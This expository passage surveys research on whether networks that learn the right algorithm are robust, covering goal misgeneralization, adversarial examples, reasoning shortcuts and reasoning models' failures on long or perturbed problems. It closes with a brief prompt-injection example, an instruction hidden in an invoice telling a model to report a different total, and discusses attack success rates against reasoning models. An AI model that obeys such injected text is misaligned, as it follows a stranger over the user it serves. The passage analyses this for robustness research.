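- *Cheese.* After training in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner, an agent went to that corner wherever the cheese was.
- *Lines and gems.* An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials.
- *Keys and chests.* An agent got rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. It trained where keys were scarce. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

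The second case is hardest to call a mistake, because nothing in the training data showed whether colour or shape mattered.

Langosco and colleagues also propose a way to distinguish this kind of failure from incompetence. They compare how likely the agent's movements are if it is pursuing some goal with how likely they are if it is only following fixed reactions. In a small grid world, this comparison gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the wrong square was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for an agent that got stuck. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

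These agents don't refute the absolute claim, because the correctness premise of the four-premise argument is false for them, as it is for any shortcut. But showing that an agent has learned to navigate, even flawlessly, isn't enough to show that it will be robust, because someone also has to check where it is going.

### How much variety prevents the failure?

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to make the agent follow the coin even when it appeared elsewhere.

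Even if the right and wrong targets differ in a few percent of training levels, an agent may still learn the wrong one. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied this percentage. With ordinary training, agents needed about 10% in two of the three games and about 1% in the third to learn the right target. Rare levels, like long carries in addition, barely affect average performance. If the reward for each level is between 0 and 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 per level on average, and training may well stop with an error of that size.

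Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead trained agents on the levels where they had the most *regret*, the gap between the reward they got and the best reward available. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese has moved, so it trains on many more of those levels. This resembles adversarial training, except that the opponent picks levels instead of altering inputs. The researchers prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum can't fail badly under any mix of the available levels.

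The method helped but didn't always work. The most flexible version was robust in every game when given the exact regret, even when only 1 in 100,000 levels was informative. Outside an experiment, designers usually have to estimate the regret. With estimates, the same version did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests, because the agent rarely discovered how much reward was available. The method also needs a correct reward in the unusual levels and some way to reach them. The *CoinRun* follow-up experiment avoids the need for a correct reward by using a method that learned from test levels without any rewards. Its agent went back for coins where the standard agent got stuck.

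### Why competence can make the failure more consistent

Suppose an agent heads for the wrong corner of a maze, 50 moves away. If it makes each move correctly 99% of the time, it gets there without a mistake on about 61% of its attempts. At 99.99%, it does so on 99.5% of them. Because the corner is the wrong target, this improvement makes the agent fail almost every time, whereas a less accurate agent might sometimes have reached the cheese by accident.

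Running the agent several times and taking the most common result doesn't help either. That works when failures are independent, but these all have the same cause.

Langosco and colleagues argue that such failures could be more dangerous than incompetence, because an agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to cause very bad outcomes, while an incompetent one can only cause accidents. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, citing Ngo and others, add that making an agent's skills more robust without correcting its goal could make matters worse. The agents in these experiments only missed coins and cheese, so the results show how such failures can happen but not how much harm they could cause.

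A consistent failure has the advantage of being easier to diagnose. Going through the wall 114 times out of 114 is much stronger evidence of an agent's target than an occasional collision would be, and designers who know the target can add levels that correct it. But they first have to test the agent in a level where the two targets differ, because in other levels greater skill only raises its score.

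## What happens when the inputs must first be read from images?

The adding and sorting networks received their numbers directly. An adder that works from photographs must first recognise each digit. In a common design, a neural network turns the pixels into symbols, such as "7", and a separate part reasons over the symbols. That second part can be an ordinary addition program, which adds any pair of numbers correctly and needs no training.

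Such a system gets a sum wrong only if the network misreads a digit, but nearly every misreading makes the sum wrong, because two errors rarely cancel. Suppose the network reads each digit correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent. It then reads all 20 digits of two ten-digit numbers correctly with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. For the system to get 98% of the sums right, the network would need to read 99.9% of digits correctly.

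An attacker needs to change only one digit and can pick whichever is easiest to get misread. If faint changes can make the network misread one digit in ten, about 88% of these sums contain at least one such digit. The resulting error can be large, since reading a leading 1 as a 7 adds six billion to the total even when the addition program works perfectly.

### What is the algorithm for recognising a cat?

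People can write down an exact rule for adding numbers but not for recognising a cat, though they might mention ears and a tail. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that networks also use patterns people don't notice.

They define a feature as any number *f*(*x*) that one can compute from an image *x*. With two classes, *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, a feature is *useful* if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is above zero. It is *robustly* useful if the average stays above zero even when an attacker makes the worst allowed change δ to every image:

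average over *x* of min over δ of *y* × *f*(*x* + δ) > 0.

A *non-robust feature* is useful but fails this second test. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between robust and non-robust features, so the network relies on a faint texture that predicts "cat" as readily as on a pair of ears.

To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered every picture in a training set so that a trained network would misclassify it. For example, a picture of a dog still looked like a dog, but the network classified it as a cat, so they labelled it "cat". They then trained a new network on the mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

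| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small photographs, ten classes) | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with each class always given the same new label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

If every dog in the training set has the label "cat", a network that learns from visible shapes will call real dogs cats and score close to zero. The 43.7% in the last row must therefore come from the faint alterations, which carried real information about cats.

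This doesn't explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Nakkiran, who built some that don't use non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are, arguing that if they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

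Whether non-robust features belong to "the underlying algorithm" depends on what makes an answer right. If the right label for a picture of a cat is whatever people would say, the faint patterns are shortcuts, and a network that uses them hasn't learned the rule. To have learned it, a network must also agree with people about altered pictures. Resistance to attack is then part of the definition, which makes the absolute claim close to true by definition. If the rule is instead the most accurate way to label ordinary photographs, the faint patterns are part of it. The absolute claim is then false, because a network could learn the rule perfectly and still be easy to fool.

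Ilyas and colleagues also describe an artificial task in which some classifiers are both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Ordinary training produces an accurate but fragile classifier, and only adversarial training produces one that is both accurate and robust. So even when a robust rule exists, training for accuracy alone won't necessarily find it.

### Can the reasoning part repair a misreading?

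Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, study a two-part system that works with probabilities. For a traffic sign, a neural network estimates the probability of each colour, shape and symbol. A *probabilistic circuit*, a model of how attributes and classes occur together, then supplies the probability of each type of sign given those attributes. The system's answer combines the two:

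P(sign | image) = Σ P(attributes | image) × P(sign | attributes),

with the sum running over all combinations of attributes.

Chen and Zhao prove that if the attributes are independent once the image is fixed, an attack can't shift the class probabilities by more than the sum of the largest shifts it can cause in the individual attributes. For example, if an attacker can shift the probabilities for colour, shape and symbol by at most 0.1 each, the probability of "no entry" can't shift by more than 0.3. The circuit doesn't appear in this limit, so they conclude that the system's robustness depends only on the network that recognises the attributes.

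That conclusion goes slightly further than the theorem, which only limits how large the shift can be. For example, a circuit that gave every sign the same probability regardless of its attributes would never change its answer, however bad the recognition. The theorem does show that this kind of reasoner doesn't magnify changes in what the network reads, but it offers no help when the network is completely wrong about an attribute.

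A reasoner can repair misreadings if the symbols contain redundancy. Suppose a no-entry sign is a red circle with a slash, and every other sign differs from it in all three attributes. If the network reports a blue circle with a slash, "no entry" is still the closest match. In general, if every two classes differ in at least *d* attributes, the right class stays closest after up to (*d* − 1)/2 misreadings, rounded down. Error-correcting codes work on the same principle. Chen and Zhao apply this principle in a second version of their system, which pools the probabilities of all attribute combinations close to each class.

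They tested both versions on adding five handwritten digits shown in pictures. They used only sequences chosen so that any two with different sums differed in all five places. On unaltered pictures, both versions were right more than 99% of the time. They then attacked one digit at a time, changing pixel values by up to 0.11. The original version's accuracy fell below 40%, but the pooled version's stayed above 80%.

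Ordinary addition doesn't have this redundancy. Changing one digit always changes the sum, so *d* is 1 and the system can't correct any misreadings. The improvement came from restricting the inputs, not from knowing how to add. Pooling can also be too broad. When Chen and Zhao pooled over all possible sequences, the system no longer used the picture, and accuracy was 29.9% with or without an attack.

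The results on real traffic signs were weaker. Both versions outperformed other systems under mild attacks, but the advantage shrank as the attacks got stronger. Attacking one attribute also damaged recognition of others, probably because the network had learned associations between them. For instance, diamond-shaped signs in the data were always white, so the network could have judged colour partly by shape. Adversarial training reduced this problem. All of these attacks targeted the attributes, and attacks aimed directly at the final answer might have done more damage.

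### The right rule with the wrong concepts

The recognition network in Chen and Zhao's system was trained on labelled attributes. Such labels are expensive, so designers often train a two-part system only on final answers and hope that the fixed rule will force the network to recognise the right things. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) study this approach in *neuro-symbolic* systems, which combine a neural network with explicit logical rules. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, they show that it can fail even when the rule is correct.

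One of their examples is a car that must stop if the light is red or a pedestrian is on the road. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops whenever it should, so training it only on "stop" and "go" labels won't correct the mistake. If the designers then reuse the network in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance won't stop for pedestrians during emergencies because the network takes them for red lights.

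Marconato and colleagues call this a *reasoning shortcut*. The system follows the rule and gives the best possible answers on its training data, but the concepts it feeds into the rule are wrong. This can also happen with addition if every training sum pairs a digit from 0 to 4 with a digit from 5 to 9. A network that reads the small digits one too high and the large digits one too low gets every training sum right, since it reads 3 + 7 as 4 + 6. Given 3 + 2, it reads 4 + 3 and answers 7 instead of 5.

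In an experiment with a similar gap in the data, the networks saw only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of handwritten digits, each with either two even digits or two odd ones. One system scored 99.3% on the sums but 0.2% on the digits, and another scored 98.1% and 0.3%. Inspecting the addition rule would not have revealed that either system was misreading the digits.

Even when the training set contained all 100 pairs of digits, between 83% and 100% of the accurate networks had reasoning shortcuts, depending on the type of system. These networks looked at both digits together, so they could read 3 and 5 as 4 and 4 without changing the total. The shortcuts disappeared when the design made the network read each digit separately. The network then has to read a 3 the same way wherever it appears, so it can only get 3 + 3 = 6 right by reading each 3 correctly.

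*Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) finds reasoning shortcuts in several kinds of neuro-symbolic system, and *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) notes that they can occur even when the rules are complete and correct and the data has no noise. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces them to symmetries in the rules. For example, the car's rule treats pedestrians and red lights alike, so swapping them doesn't change its answers. György and colleagues' learner had the same problem when two rules were mirror images of each other.

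Adding a second task can remove the ambiguity about which digits produced a sum. For example, if a network must also predict the product, a sum of 8 and a product of 15 can only come from 3 and 5. In Marconato and colleagues' experiment, training on both tasks raised digit-recognition scores above 98% in all three systems. Labelling some of the concepts also helped, but for sums with missing pairs it worked well only in combination with other remedies, and even then not in every system.

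On real driving scenes, a system trained only on the correct actions scored 71.4% on actions and 39.4% on the 21 concepts behind them, such as whether the road was clear. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5% but lowered the action score to 68.2%. Designers who compared the two systems only by their action scores would have picked the one that identified the concepts less accurately.

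### Ignoring position can make a network easier to fool

Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, find that building in *shift invariance*, which makes a network ignore where an object is in the picture, can make the network easier to attack. Yet ignoring position seems to be part of any correct rule for recognising a cat, since a cat is still a cat wherever it appears.

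Their simplest example has two training pictures, one with a white dot on a grey background and one with a black dot in the same place. Grey pixels have the value 0, the white dot 1 and the black dot −1. A *linear* classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds the results. If it can put all its weight on the dot's pixel, an attacker has to turn the dot grey, a change of size 1, to reach the boundary between the classes.

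A shift-invariant linear classifier has to work wherever the dot is, so its best option is to weight every pixel equally. It then sees only the picture's total brightness, which is 1 for the white dot. In a picture with *d* pixels, an attacker can reduce this total to 0 by darkening every pixel by 1/*d*. The size of that change, measured as the square root of the summed squares, is

√(*d* × (1/*d*)²) = 1/√*d*.

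For a 28 by 28 pixel picture, this is 1/28. Each pixel gets darker by about 0.0013, and the white dot is still clearly visible. The gap between the classes, called the *margin*, shrinks from 2 to 2/√*d*.

Singla and colleagues prove that an idealised convolutional network with two layers and infinitely many filters learns this brightness rule from the two pictures. Real convolutional networks were about as fragile as the theory predicts.

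A shift-invariant rule need not be this fragile, however. A rule that outputs "white" when the brightest pixel is further from grey than the darkest one also ignores position, but an attacker would have to change the picture by about 0.71 to reach its boundary, however large the picture is. Training leads to the fragile rule, even though both rules classify the dot correctly wherever it is.

The experiments on real images support the same conclusion. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, shift-invariant networks and fully connected ones (in which every unit receives every pixel) were about equally accurate on clean images. The fully connected networks were more robust to attack, especially when the attacker could make larger changes. Singla and colleagues also varied the padding around the image, which made otherwise identical networks more or less shift-invariant, and the more invariant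 ones were less robust. This is probably their best evidence, because little else differed between the networks.

SVHN is a collection of house numbers photographed from the street. On clean SVHN pictures, ResNets, a widely used convolutional design that is only approximately shift-invariant, were much more accurate than fully connected networks. They were less accurate under attack, particularly when the attacks were strong. ResNets differ from fully connected networks in many other ways, so shift invariance may explain only part of this gap. The attacks used only ten steps from a single starting point, and a more thorough search might have found more errors in both kinds of network.

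Singla and colleagues found an exception in artificial data. When each class consisted of random patterns, the average change needed to fool a network was 0.033 for a convolutional network and 0.113 for a fully connected one. When the classes consisted of waves of different frequencies, the convolutional network was more robust, at 0.272 against 0.129. Shifting a wave gives a combination of waves already in the data, whereas shifting a random pattern gives a new pattern that the network must also classify. The effect of shift invariance therefore depends on the data, even when the invariance is correct.

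### Robustness that appears late in training

Robustness can also change while accuracy stays the same. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, kept training image networks long after their test accuracy had settled, and tested them on adversarial images at intervals. The networks became more robust to these images, although they never trained on them. Humayun and colleagues call this *delayed robustness*, by analogy with grokking. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, it began after about 10,000 training steps. By 200,000 steps, the network was almost as accurate on adversarial images as on ordinary ones.

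The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 0.03, 0.06, 0.10, 0.13, 0.16 or 0.20. They changed pixels in steps of 0.0156, each chosen to increase the network's error, with 100 steps for MNIST and 10 for the other image collections. Ten steps add up to only 0.156, so an attack that started from the original picture couldn't have used the full allowance of 0.16 or 0.20. Humayun and colleagues also tried AutoAttack, a stronger set of different attacks, and again found that robustness rose late in training.

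Humayun and colleagues base their explanation on the shape of the function that the network computes. Many networks consist of units that switch on or off, and the output changes in a straight line between the points where units switch. Early in training, many of these switching points lie close to the training pictures, so a small change to a picture can cross several of them. Late in training, they move away from the pictures and gather near the boundaries between classes. The researchers can't yet explain why this happens so late.

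A second group has since reproduced the effect. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, used AutoAttack on several types of network, including image networks and small language models. They connect the effect to *massive activations*, a handful of internal values that grow far larger than the rest. If **x** is the input to a unit with weights **w** and bias *b*, its distance from the unit's switching point is

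|**w** · **x** + *b*| / ‖**w**‖,

so one very large entry in **x** can push the input far away from many switching points at once.

To test this, Fahradyan and colleagues set the four largest values to zero in a small language model trained on Shakespeare. The share of its predictions that stayed the same under attack fell from 59% to 2%. Setting four random values to zero lowered it only to 57%. But removing the largest values also cut the model's ordinary accuracy from 63% to 26%, so general damage to the network may explain some of the lost stability.

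In modular addition, the switching points moved away from the data as the network grokked, so robustness and learning the rule may have a common cause there. The image networks are different because their test accuracy had already settled. The share of ordinary pictures in the error set *E* barely changed, but *E* moved further from the pictures that the networks got right.

Delayed robustness may not appear in most practical networks. In Humayun and colleagues' experiments, it was absent or came much later in networks with *batch normalisation*, which rescales internal values during training. They note that nearly all high-performing networks use batch normalisation. Their analysis suggests that it keeps the switching points close to the training data. Training such networks for longer therefore can't be relied on to make them robust.

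## Do language models that reason step by step become more robust?

Training a network for longer is one way to use more computation. A language model can also use more computation on a single question by writing out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers now train many models, usually called reasoning models, to do this.

Writing out steps should help because many procedures need more steps on larger problems, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers and so can do only a fixed amount of work before it produces each token. In the light-switch task, for example, a transformer that writes down the light's state after each instruction doesn't need the fragile shortcut of counting toggles. It only has to combine the latest state with the next instruction, and it can repeat this for as many instructions as there are.

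*Think Fast* (2026) measured how far leading models can reason without writing anything down. In one task, models had to follow a chain of facts, such as that Anna's manager is Ben and Ben's manager is Carla. The best models could reliably follow only five or six links. Models can follow much longer chains when they write out their reasoning. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) describes how Gemini 3 Pro plans how to rearrange stacked blocks, using its text as working memory while it searches down a tower for the block it needs. The model still did well when the researchers disguised the puzzle, so it probably wasn't just recalling solutions to familiar block puzzles.

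In the four-premise argument, written steps mainly help with learnability, because the network has to learn only one step at a time instead of the whole procedure. They don't guarantee correct execution, because even a tiny chance of error at each step adds up over a long calculation. A model that notices and corrects its errors can reduce this risk.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

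In 2025, researchers argued over whether such models fail on long problems because they can't reason or because of how the problems are set. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player uses three pegs to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length.

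The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and a simulator checked every move. On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds dropped to nearly zero. As the puzzles approached the size at which this happened, the reasoning models started to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left.

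Shojaee and colleagues put an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size as without the algorithm. The same thing happened with a puzzle about swapping the positions of red and blue checkers.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) made two main objections. First, long solutions might not fit in the models' output. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows Tower of Hanoi solutions for 12 or 13 disks at most. Second, Shojaee and colleagues had counted the models' answers as failures on River Crossing puzzles that have no solution. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too. With a boat for three people, the puzzle can't be solved for six or more pairs.

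The second objection was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases. They point out that most models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. They also dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. The output limit doesn't explain the failures on smaller puzzles, because accuracy was already collapsing at seven or eight disks, and eight disks take only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens.

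Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit, and suggests that models cut their answers short because they misjudge how much they can write. Some outputs in a replication did break off with a remark about length. But Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks, the first illegal or wrong move typically came after about 40 moves, whereas a model that only stopped early would have left a correct but unfinished list.

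Lawsen also asked several models for a short program to print the solution for 15 disks, and they did very well, although he ran only a few trials. The program is famous, so the models may have recalled it from their training data. Still, the result is compatible with what Shojaee and colleagues found. A model can know an algorithm well enough to write it down but be unable to carry out hundreds of steps without a mistake.

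*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) suggests that small random errors accumulate over many steps, which would explain the failures without a failure of reasoning or an output limit. It gave models a very simple rule for the Tower of Hanoi. To find which disk to move at step *n*, they had to write *n* in binary and find the position of the last 1, counting from the right. For example, step 12 is 1100 in binary, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still fell as the number of moves grew, in the way one would expect from accumulating errors.

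Even a constant error rate can look like a sudden collapse when each extra disk doubles the number of moves. This table assumes that every move has the same independent chance of being right:

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0% | 2% | 66% |

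Shojaee and colleagues argue that choosing tokens at random isn't the main cause of the collapse. They ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which makes it always pick the most likely token, and it collapsed slightly earlier, at eight disks instead of nine. This rules out unlucky token choices, but errors could still accumulate because the model's most likely token can be wrong.

A constant error rate can't explain everything, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but got only about four moves into the three-pair River Crossing, which takes 11. Lawsen's explanation is that some puzzles require a search at each step, whereas the next move in the Tower of Hanoi is easy to work out. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that River Crossing puzzles of this size are rare online, so the models had seen few examples. If so, the models are better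 at carrying out familiar procedures than unfamiliar ones, like the models that could undo common ciphers but not rare ones.

### Letting a computer carry out the steps

A model that makes mistakes when it follows a procedure can instead write a program and let a computer run it. The exact algorithm then runs outside the network, as it did in the systems that read digits from pictures and passed them to an ordinary addition program. Here, though, the network also has to write the program.

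*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) compared the two approaches on a task made of many easy steps. A hidden rule turns a string of bits into a 0 or a 1. Each term in the rule is "on" if four particular bits are all 1, and the output is 1 if an odd number of terms are on. The model receives the first *g* terms and 32 input-output examples, and has to find the next term. The prompt gives one of that term's four bits, so the model has to pick the other three from 12, which leaves 220 possibilities.

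For each example, the model has to work out which known terms are on and remove their effect from the output. The remainder shows whether the next term is on. With 127 known terms, about half can be on in each example, so the model has to check roughly 2,000 terms across the 32 examples. A single mistake makes the remainder for that example wrong.

Koplow and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, both set to reason at length:

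| Known terms | Sol, text only | Sol, with code | Opus, text only | Opus, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Four of Sol's six failures with code in the last row were server errors. Without code, both models were close to random guessing at 255 terms, although the method is the same as for 15. So leading models of 2026 can still fail to carry out a procedure correctly when it gets long enough, even when they write out their reasoning.

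A second experiment tested whether models need to run the code or only to have written it. Two smaller Qwen models first solved a step with 31 known terms by running a program. Koplow and colleagues then left the program and its output in the conversation, switched off code execution and asked for the next step. Accuracy was at most 0.4%, about the same as guessing, and three chances to revise the answer didn't help. This fits the finding that models given the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi got no further than they had without it.

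Running code therefore satisfies the execution premise, at least for steps that a program can express. The network still has to understand the problem, write the right program and decide to use it. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which a model reasoned its way to a confident wrong answer without using the code tool, but used the tool correctly when it didn't write out its reasoning.

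Shojaee and colleagues barred tools because they wanted to test reasoning. They compare a model that uses tools to a student who uses software in an integration exam. They doubt that a model that can't follow steps reliably could write complex code. Koplow and colleagues' results are evidence against that doubt, since the same models that failed to follow steps reliably did well at writing code. For someone who only needs the right answer, it makes little difference whether the network or the computer carries out the algorithm.

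### Problems that change while the method stays the same

Besides testing execution on long procedures, researchers change the details of short problems to see whether a model has learned the method or only the particular question. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 grade-school word problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. In harder versions, they added two clauses that change the calculation, such as a further discount. In another set, they added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

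All of the models wrote out their reasoning. These are the percentages that four of them got right:

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra steps | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87 | 79 | 42 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 95 | 88 | 63 |
| o1-mini | 93 | 95 | 89 | 66 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 93 | 94 | 77 |

Changing the names and numbers made little difference to the stronger models. Mirzadeh and colleagues took the drops in other models' performance as a sign of pattern-matching, but they concede that these drops aren't statistically significant under the assumptions of a critique by Ivanova and colleagues.

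The irrelevant clause had a much larger effect. In one problem, someone picks 44, 58 and 88 kiwis on three days, and five of the last batch are smaller than average. The total is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. In another, the task is to find the total cost at current prices, and the irrelevant clause is that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90.

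Some of the other problems are less clear. One asks how much more some loaves cost than some muffins "if we plan to donate" a few of each. A reader could reasonably think that the donated items shouldn't count, because people usually assume that a question mentions something for a reason. That assumption can't excuse the mistake about last year's prices, since that question states which prices apply. Giving some models eight solved versions of the same problem without the clause didn't help either.

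These models were from 2024, and the two trained to reason at length, o1-mini and o1-preview, did best. This suggests, but does not prove, that longer reasoning helps a model ignore irrelevant information.

In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of school competition problems, and wrote two new versions of each with as few edits as possible. The original method still works on the simple version but not on the hard one.

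o1-mini scored 94.3% on the original problems, 95.0% on the simple versions and 78.5% on the hard ones. GPT-4o scored 67.0%, 62.0% and 39.4%. Huang and colleagues note that an earlier study, which changed the numbers in MATH problems, found much larger drops in older models. They count the smaller drops on the simple versions as progress.

Scores drop on the hard versions partly because the mathematics is harder. To find out how many errors had a different cause, Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers from each of two models. They judged that about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's came from applying the old method or assumptions where they no longer held. These percentages are rough because the samples are so small.

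One original problem is to find the probability that three people chosen from ten at a round table were sitting together, which is 1/12. In the hard version, the three are ordered, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The second person must then be in the middle, which is true in a third of the arrangements where the three sit together, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated the new condition as the old one and correctly solved the original problem instead, answering 1/12.

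A short program could list all 720 ordered choices and count the 20 that qualify. Huang and colleagues barred code because they found that brute-force search solved many of the problems easily. A model that can run code may not need to find the clever method, so it has less opportunity to use the wrong one. But a program that counted arrangements for the old condition would still give 1/12.

### Weaknesses in newer models

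Research from 2026 suggests that the best models now perform well despite many changes to how a problem is presented. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, rewrote problems from AIME, a demanding American school competition, in 13 ways that left the mathematics unchanged. Some versions reversed the order of the words, some mixed in the text of a second problem, and others arranged the text in a zigzag across a grid. The prompt explained how to undo most of the changes, so a patient person could recover the original with pen and paper.

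GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Models with publicly available weights lost much more, averaging 47% for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and 53% for a 7-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Some of these losses may come from answers that were too long, because Golikov and colleagues counted any answer that reached 32,000 tokens as wrong.

The strong models did better on some versions than on others. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% on the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth across the rows of a grid, but 65% when it ran up and down the columns. The mathematics was identical, so the difference must come from recovering the text. As with the adder that reads photographs, a system can fail on a problem it is able to solve because it misreads the input.

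*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) points out that Golikov and colleagues tested each change at only one strength and used ciphers and reversals instead of natural variation. Ordinary typing errors may be harder to handle. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), simulated typing errors lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 14.7 percentage points when it reasoned at length, the largest drop among the leading models tested. Its accuracy on clean text was nearly the same with and without this reasoning, so the paper concludes that reasoning makes the disruption worse.

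That conclusion is based on a sample of 100. Typing errors can also destroy information, while reversing the words of a sentence can't. If an error turns a 7 into an 8, the original answer is no longer correct, and a model that works through the problem faithfully will get a different result.

Altering tasks also lowers accuracy in longer conversations, though by a smaller amount. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on altered multi-turn scientific tasks. Average accuracy fell from 88.7% to 83.2%.

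In long written reasoning, earlier text can also interfere with later steps. Golikov and colleagues gave models several unrelated problems in a single prompt and scored only the last one. All five models with public weights did worse on the last problem when others came before it, while the commercial models were less affected. In the models whose attention the researchers could measure, the middle and late layers still gave 10% to 16.5% of their attention to the earlier problems. Writing out steps gives a model more memory, but everything it has written stays in that memory and competes for attention, as extra items did in the longer lists described earlier.

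### Does more reasoning help against an attacker?

These benchmarks used the same changes for every model. An attacker who tried many irrelevant sentences and kept the one that caused the most errors would presumably do more damage, just as searching for the worst changes hurt NeuroSAT far more than random changes did. Adding an irrelevant sentence to a mathematical problem is a sound perturbation as long as it leaves the question unchanged, so anyone can check whether such an attack has worked.

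Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether attacks succeed less often when a model uses more *inference-time computation*, which is the computation used to answer a question rather than to train the model. They let o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer, without any adversarial training for the tasks. Longer reasoning made the models more robust to a variety of attacks. In many cases, the share of successful attacks fell towards zero, but they report important exceptions.

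The benefit also depends on what the attacker can see. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar improvement in smaller models with public weights, such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, but more computation consistently made the models less robust when their intermediate reasoning was accessible. A plausible reason is that longer reasoning has more chances to include a damaging statement. If each step independently had a 1% chance of including one, the chance of at least one would be about 10% over ten steps and 63% over a hundred. A model that hides its reasoning would be safe from this as long as its final answer was harmless.

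*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps most when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. In its experiments, additional computation improved robustness more in models that were already fairly robust, for instance because of adversarial training. If this is right, longer reasoning can add to the effect of adversarial training but can't replace it.

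Success rates like these can combine two kinds of failure. Suppose someone asks a model to add up the amounts on an invoice, and a stranger has hidden an instruction in the document to report a different total. If the extra text causes the model to add incorrectly, the model has failed to carry out the algorithm. If it adds correctly but reports the stranger's total, it has followed the wrong person's instructions. Only the first kind of failure is relevant to whether learning the algorithm for a task makes a model robust.

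An ordinary addition program can't fail in the second way, because it takes in only numbers and never treats them as instructions. A language model receives the request and the invoice as one stream of text, so it needs some way of deciding whose instructions to follow, and getting better at addition doesn't provide one. The model's written steps can help to tell the failures apart, for example if they contain the right total and the final answer doesn't. However, those steps don't always show how the model reached its answer.

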